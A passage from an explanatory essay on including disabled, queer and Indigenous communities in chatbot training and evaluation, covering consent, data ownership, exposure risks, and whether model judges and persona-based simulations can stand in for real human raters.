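| WinoQueer | Survey answers and tweets | 16 models from 2018–2022, up to 1.5 billion parameters |
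| Ottobock's library | Annotated images | None reported |
| PRISM | Ratings of replies | None in the main study |
| Community Alignment | Choices between replies | Two Llama models from 2024, up to 70 billion parameters, with GPT-4o's choices |
| STELA | Views behind 38 rules | None |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Statements and votes | Two models of the same design as Claude Instant 1.2, from 2023 |

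The age of the models matters most for WinoQueer. A small model from 2019 may have been trained on little writing by LGBTQ+ people, so four million tweets could change it a great deal. A current model has probably been trained on far more of it, and its developer has already trained it not to repeat insults, so the same tweets have less to improve. Rules might work better on newer models, which can follow more detailed instructions, but that needs testing too.

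### Describing an experience without the skill

A chatbot fine-tuned on 50,000 posts by wheelchair users may learn to explain why people dislike being called inspiring, in words that any of those users would recognise. It may still miss a new form of condescension that none of them described.

A good test would keep some situations out of the training data. The developer could train on posts about supermarkets and restaurants, then have wheelchair users judge the chatbot's replies about gyms and airports. If the chatbot also stopped congratulating wheelchair users for catching a plane, it would have learned something more general than a list of compliments to avoid. WinoQueer partly met this standard because its test questions came from a survey rather than from the training text, but it measured only which sentences a model assigned high probability.

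Some of what a wheelchair user knows may never be written down. At a shop entrance she can tell, perhaps without being able to say how, whether her front wheels will clear the lip and whether the man hurrying over will hold the door or grab her chair. Part of the problem is the kind of data, since video or measurements of doorways could teach a model some of this. A chatbot can also correctly report that an entrance has a step without having her skill. The skill matters more when a user asks whether she will manage alone, and the honest answer may be to give the height of the step and let her decide.

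### Consent and ownership

The people in these projects agreed to different things. Felkner and colleagues told survey respondents that short excerpts from their answers would go into a public test and that the full answers would stay confidential. The people who wrote the tweets made no such agreement. Twitter's terms allowed researchers to collect their posts, but many of them presumably never knew it had happened.

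Ottobock says that contributors to its image library gave informed consent, and that anyone who downloads the images must register and agree to use them responsibly. Registration creates a record of who has the data, though it can't prevent misuse. Mary Gray, an anthropologist at Microsoft, argues in the company's article that people should also be able to change their minds later. That is hard to arrange once a library is public, because Ottobock could delete a photograph from its own copy but not from other people's copies or from models already trained on it.

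Microsoft says that communities own and manage the libraries they make with its software. But an organisation usually acts for them, and Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that power may be unequal between advocacy groups and their members. Ottobock sets the terms of use together with the community, and it also sells the products in many of the pictures. Ottobock and the community could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether to show people who prefer not to wear a prosthesis.

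Indigenous groups have developed principles for data that belongs to a people as well as to individuals. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019:

- Collective benefit: the data should help the community it comes from.
- Authority to control: Indigenous peoples should decide how others use it.
- Responsibility: those who use it should show how they are supporting the community.
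- Ethics: the people's rights and welfare should come first throughout.

The CARE principles complement an older set, called FAIR, under which researchers should make data easy to find and reuse. A free library on Hugging Face meets that standard well, but its makers give up much of their control over it. Te Hiku Media instead keeps its Māori recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires that any benefit flow back to the people the data came from. Under CARE, one speaker's consent would not be enough, because a story or chant may belong to a whole tribe.

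Keeping control of the data may mean that large commercial models go on handling the language badly. If outsiders obtain the data anyway, they may sell Māori people a service built from their own voices. Kirk and colleagues similarly point out that people whose preference data improves a chatbot don't usually share in the profits.

### When being included means being exposed

Some knowledge is useful partly because outsiders don't have it. Queer people in a country that criminalises them may have ways of recognising one another or finding a safe doctor. A chatbot that learned these could help a frightened teenager, but it could also explain them to the police. The teachers in Hawai'i had a similar worry about cultural material when they asked for their reports to stay on local computers.

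Even a successful project can put people at risk. A list of the stereotypes that hurt a community most helps developers test for them, but harassers can also use it to choose what to say. PRISM links each participant's conversations, some about abortion or religion, to a detailed personal profile. The researchers removed names and forbid users of the data to identify anyone, but they admit that privacy risks remain.

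Wheelchair users risk little if every chatbot learns that they dislike the shopping compliment, and many have already said so in public. A community with more to lose could let a developer test a model on private questions and report only the score, or could supply a rule without the stories behind it. It could also refuse altogether, and a developer that respected the refusal would have to leave that gap in the model.

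## Can a model stand in for the people themselves?

Having people help train and test a chatbot is slow and expensive, and the work can hurt them, as it did the Korean testers. A language model can rate thousands of replies overnight, and no one has to read the insults. Munir and colleagues attribute the spread of models as raters to this speed and low cost. Models have also learned much of what disabled people have written about condescension, so a developer might reasonably ask whether its panel still needs wheelchair users.

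Developers replace human raters with models in three ways. They can use a model judge, which rates replies without being assigned an identity. They can use persona prompting, telling the model to answer as a member of a group, such as a woman who uses a wheelchair. Or they can interview a real person at length and have the model answer new questions as that person would.

### A judge with no stated identity

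Model judges do well on material that people agree about. For *PersonaHate* (2026), six models labelled machine-written posts for hate speech, and three people labelled 400 of them. The models matched the human majority on 87% of the 400 posts and on 98% of the 281 where all three people agreed, which implies a match on only about 61% of the other 119. A developer could sensibly let models handle obvious abuse, which would spare people the worst of it. However, the compliment about shopping would probably be among the disputed items.

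*PersonaHate* also found that the models agreed with the human majority (0.73, where 1 is perfect) more than people agreed with each other (0.41). This comparison makes the models look better than they should, because the majority view of three people varies less than one person's view. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that comparisons with pooled labels often made models look as good as people, or better. When it compared models and people on equal terms, people did better overall on all three of its tests. Two of the judging methods it covers come from software engineering, so the effect may differ in size for judgements of offence.

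The results also depend on which model is used as the judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that each model's judgments were fairly consistent, but different models often disagreed, especially about cultural sensitivity.

The wording of the question also matters. Phutane and colleagues had four language models from 2024 score the same comments as their disabled and non-disabled raters. Asked how toxic the ableist comments were, disabled raters averaged 7.07 out of 10, while the models gave between 5.32 and 6.91. Some of the largest gaps were on backhanded praise. Disabled raters gave 8.40 to a comment telling a blind person that their fashion sense was amazing "even though you can't see", while Google's Gemini gave it 2.60. Asked how ableist the comments were, Anthropic's Claude scored them higher than disabled raters did. It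 also gave 6.6 to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, which disabled raters scored at 1.33. A moderator who relied on that score might delete a disabled person's explanation of why a word is hurtful.

### Telling a model who to be

An obvious remedy for a model judge that misses what a group would notice is to tell it to answer as a member of that group. The newest direct test of this on offensive language is *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026). It compared 23 freely downloadable models with people who had rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness, along with other texts for politeness and intimacy. When given no persona, the models produced ratings closest to those of white and college-educated raters.

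Personas made models' offensiveness ratings less similar to those of the groups that developers would most want to add. Occhipinti and colleagues scored the similarity between a model's spread of ratings and a group's from 0 to 1. When instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, answered as a Black person, their similarity to Black raters fell by 0.074. The corresponding drops were 0.035 for women and 0.087 for Black women.

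The models seem to have exaggerated how easily these groups take offence. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters' scores averaged 0.052 above the overall mean, but the Black persona raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's scores were almost the same as everyone else's, yet the woman persona raised the models' scores by 0.039. Before instruction tuning, personas did help the same models with every group, so the tuning is a likely cause. But the untuned models were worse raters to begin with.

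A more detailed persona doesn't reliably help. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the available characteristics on five small models. Agreement with human raters was usually best with one to three characteristics and fell when the prompt listed them all. For offensiveness, three of the five models did best with no persona. Four of the five did better with a persona when rating toxicity, but that task allowed 255 combinations, and the best of so many will look good partly by luck.

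Larger commercial models have the same difficulty. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to estimate how offensive three age groups found a set of comments. With personas, the model's estimates were off by more than 19 percentage points on average, and by 28 for people aged 50 and over. Adding human ratings, about 26 of them from people aged 50 and over, cut the error for that group to about 5 points. Most of this improvement may have come from the human ratings alone, since an average of 26 ratings is often fairly accurate.

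These three studies all used ratings from the same 2023 dataset, so they are not independent evidence about offensiveness. If the dataset's raters were unusual, all three results could be misleading in the same way. None of them tested a disabled persona on offensiveness.

### Misportrayal and flattening

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) examined what models write when they answer as someone else. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and tested four models from 2023, including GPT-4, with 16 identities such as "Black woman", "non-binary person" and "person with impaired vision". Some participants answered for themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. For each question, the researchers collected 100 answers from each group and 100 from each model answering as that group.

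In one study, researchers called it misportrayal when a model's answers were closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to what members said about themselves. They measured closeness in six ways, using shared words, similar meaning and a multiple-choice version of each answer. They tested four models, which gave 24 comparisons per group on the question of what it is like to belong to that group in America. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, speaking as a person with impaired vision, focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border.

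Flattening means a model's answers vary less than the group's own. It occurred in all four models, for nearly every group and measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five multiple-choice options. When answering as non-binary people, the models repeatedly described others ignoring their pronouns, while one real participant explained that they use both "he" and "they".

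Wang and colleagues found no clear misportrayal when models rated messages for toxicity, because personas barely changed the ratings. But their study used only three messages for toxicity and compared only racial groups on them, so it is weak evidence that personas are harmless in rating tasks and does little to contradict Occhipinti and colleagues' later results.

### How training could cause both

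Wang and colleagues argue that models misportray groups because text about a group differs from text by its members. Web pages rarely include information about which groups their authors belong to, so a model told to speak as a blind person draws on text that contains the word "blind", and sighted people may have written much of that text.

The researchers tested this idea by replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, since people's names do appear beside their own writing. The answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way. This method won't work for wheelchair users, because no name indicates that someone uses a wheelchair.

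They attribute flattening to training that rewards models for producing likely text, which discourages unusual answers. This seems incomplete. Suppose 20% of a group's comments on a compliment object to it, and a model gives an objection the probability *p*. Its average training penalty is −0.2 ln *p* − 0.8 ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest, at 0.50, when *p* is 0.2 and rises to 0.80 when *p* is 0.02. Training on text alone therefore penalises a model for giving the minority's objections too little probability, provided that those comments are in the corpus.

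Instruction tuning may be the larger cause. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how evenly models spread their probability over the five possible ratings, from 0 (all on one rating) to 1 (perfectly even). The average was 0.92 before instruction tuning and 0.27 after. The earlier figure isn't ideal either, since a nearly even spread may mean the model has little information about the answer.

Developers can make a model's answers more random, but Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 started writing nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

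### A panel with the right average

In an invented example, 100 wheelchair users score the compliment about shopping from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very harmful). The developer also asks a model to produce scores for 100 simulated wheelchair users.

| Score | Real wheelchair users | Simulated wheelchair users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 |
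| Average | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The averages are identical, but a fifth of the real wheelchair users find the compliment very harmful, while no simulated one scores it above 2. A developer who checked only the averages would conclude that the simulation works. If the developer's rule is to rewrite any reply that at least 10% of the group scores 3 or 4, they would remove the compliment with the real panel but not with the simulated one.

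The simulated scores' standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 27% of the real scores'. That is realistic for simulated opinion surveys. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated respondents kept about 24% of the real spread on average. They kept about 70% on attitudes to homosexuality in Singapore, perhaps because the models had learned that people there disagree about it. A model may likewise reproduce a well-known disagreement but not one that few people outside the group have heard of, such as the disagreement over praise for buying milk.

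Even a simulation with the right number of people at each score can misrepresent who they are. Suppose 20% of wheelchair users object to the compliment, and the same people object to a remark about being "confined" to a wheelchair. If a simulation gets both percentages right but assigns the objections at random, only about 4% of simulated users will object to both. The developer would then miss that the chatbot repeatedly offends the same people.

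Kumagae and Kaneko looked for this problem in two American surveys of values and politics (*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, 2026). For each real person, they found the simulated person with the most similar answers to 100 questions. For the people with the poorest matches, they compared the size of the mismatch with what a second sample of real people would give. A ratio of 1 means that the simulation covers the population as well as real people would. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. A simple program that drew each answer at random, in proportion to how often real people gave it, scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other, better than all six models, though it had the advantage of using the real people's answers. More capable models, such as GPT-5.4, got closer to the program's scores and in some settings beat them.

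### Agents built from interviews

A model might do better if it had more information about a person than a few demographic facts. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, asking for their life story and views on society. The researchers then gave the model the transcript and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. In the latest version of the study, the simulations run on Claude Opus 5.5.

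Accuracy was the share of questions that the simulation answered the same way as the person. People don't always give the same answer twice, so participants retook the survey two weeks later.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
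| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving the model demographic facts made its predictions barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Giving it the interview achieved about half of the possible improvement. This agrees with Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that a person's own record predicts their ratings much better than their demographic group does.

With demographic facts alone, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted political groups. Using interviews and survey answers together reduced that gap to 5.2 points, the same as the difference in how consistent the people themselves were. The gap between racial groups was small, but interviews alone widened it by 1.8 points. Gender made almost no difference. Park and colleagues also compared people by education, income and religious attendance, but those comparisons don't show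 how well the method would work for disabled people.

The simulated answers still varied less than the real ones. They had 70% of the real spread when the model was given demographic facts and 87% when it was given interviews and surveys. Interviews didn't help the model predict what people did in games played for real money, so they may reveal people's opinions better than their behaviour.

Nobody in this study rated chatbot replies, and a general life story may not mention compliments from strangers. A developer could interview 100 wheelchair users about such encounters and test whether the simulations predict their ratings. The developer would still have to find and pay them, so the method saves money only if the interviews are reused many times.

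### The case for limited use

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for simulation. It asked models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, rather than to answer as a member of one of those groups. It then compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of each group. For women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. Models also predicted a group's judgments better than individual people did, including the group's own members.

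Three to five people is a low standard, however. If 40% of women find a comment toxic, the average of four women's yes-or-no answers will typically miss that figure by about 24 percentage points. The result still matters because many datasets have only three to five labels per item. The models did worse on narrower groups and less common ones. People were significantly better than most models at spotting where men and non-binary people would differ. Wheelchair users are a small group, so their judgments may be among the harder to estimate.

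*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), part of a project run jointly with a simulation company, distinguishes three uses of simulated people. Researchers can explore ideas with them, substitute them for a human sample, or predict how a population will react to something new. The paper warns that researchers often cite evidence for the first use to justify the third. A developer could safely use simulated wheelchair users to check whether a survey question is confusing, because real wheelchair users would answer the survey afterwards. Wang and colleagues also accept simulated people in pilot studies and in work that would expose real people to distressing material. They suggest varying personas by something other than demographic group, since random personal details produced a similar or wider range of ideas without assuming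 that identity determines what people think.

Models can also find the items that deserve human attention. Suppose a chatbot has produced 10,000 replies, of which 200 are condescending, and a model flags 500 replies, including 150 of the condescending ones. Wheelchair users can then read 500 replies instead of 10,000. To learn about the 50 that the model missed, they would also have to read some unflagged replies. A random sample of 200 would include no condescending replies about 35% of the time, while a random sample of 1,000 would almost always include at least one.

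The wheelchair users should judge each reply before they see the model's label. Munir and colleagues warn that people who check a model's labels tend to anchor on them, so a reviewer might accept "harmless" for a reply she would otherwise have marked harmful.

### Being predicted and being asked

Some people object to replacing participants with a model even if it simulates them perfectly. A program might predict every citizen's vote correctly, but few people would accept its forecast in place of an election, because voting gives people authority over the result. Wang and colleagues make a related argument that simulating members of groups others have long spoken for, such as wheelchair users, continues that practice. For example, researchers have blindfolded sighted people instead of recruiting blind ones, and relatives and carers have pressed for medical treatment of autism while many autistic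 people wanted accommodations and less stigma.

A simulated panel also can't do everything a real one can. A wheelchair user can refuse to take part, demand better pay, tell a journalist what she saw, or say that the developer is asking the wrong question. A model could generate a complaint about the question, but the developer could delete it without anyone else knowing.

A defender of simulation could reply that rating a supermarket chatbot is nothing like voting. Most companies will never recruit wheelchair users to test a minor update, so without a simulated panel there may be no panel at all. Amin and colleagues, who make the statistical case for models, agree that high-stakes decisions may require the people affected to take part, however accurate the estimates are. It seems reasonable to use simulation to screen routine updates, and to involve real wheelchair users in deciding which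 harms count and whether to release the product. But once a company has cheap predictions, it may come to see asking people as a waste of money and stop doing it for important decisions too.

### Checking a simulation against real members

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical test for deciding whether a model can replace a human rater. The test takes three human ratings of each item, swaps one for the model's and measures how much agreement changes. It repeats this on many random samples of items and ratings. By default, the model passes if the developer can be confident that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough for the test. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed 35% of the time with a standard prompt and 47% with the best of five prompting methods.

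A model can pass the test without matching a small group's ratings, because the test draws the ratings it replaces from the whole panel. Omar and colleagues suggest running it separately within each group. For wheelchair users, that means at least 300 ratings, three for each of 100 replies. They also recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement in Microsoft's "pity and glorification" category was 0.09, so the test may not apply to the shopping compliment.

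For disputed replies, a developer would have to compare the full spread of ratings. It could recruit two separate panels of 100 wheelchair users, have both rate a varied set of replies that are new to the model, and count how many people strongly object to each reply. If 20% of wheelchair users object strongly, the two panels will often differ by several percentage points by chance, and sometimes by as much as 11. A simulation that is consistently about as close to each panel as the panels are to each other has done as well as can be expected. The developer should also check whether the same people object to several replies, and whether the simulation works for subgroups such as older wheelchair users. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a framework for validating simulated research, similarly recommends checking groups and individuals as well as overall distributions, and treats a group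 with too little human data as unresolved.

Passing would justify using that model with that prompt, for that group and that kind of reply. A new version of the model could behave differently. Park and colleagues found that, given only demographic facts, the older GPT-4o compressed the spread of answers very little, while Claude Opus 5.5 compressed it noticeably. An upgrade can therefore make flattening worse. People change too, as they reclaim slurs or tire of phrases they once tolerated. The chatbot may also develop a form of condescension not covered by the test. If the developer publishes the test replies and ratings, later models may learn them and pass without improving.

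The developer would therefore have to repeat the full comparison whenever it changed the model or the prompt. Between those checks, it could pay a small panel of wheelchair users to rate a random sample of new replies each month, and stop relying on the simulation if its ratings began to diverge from the panel's.
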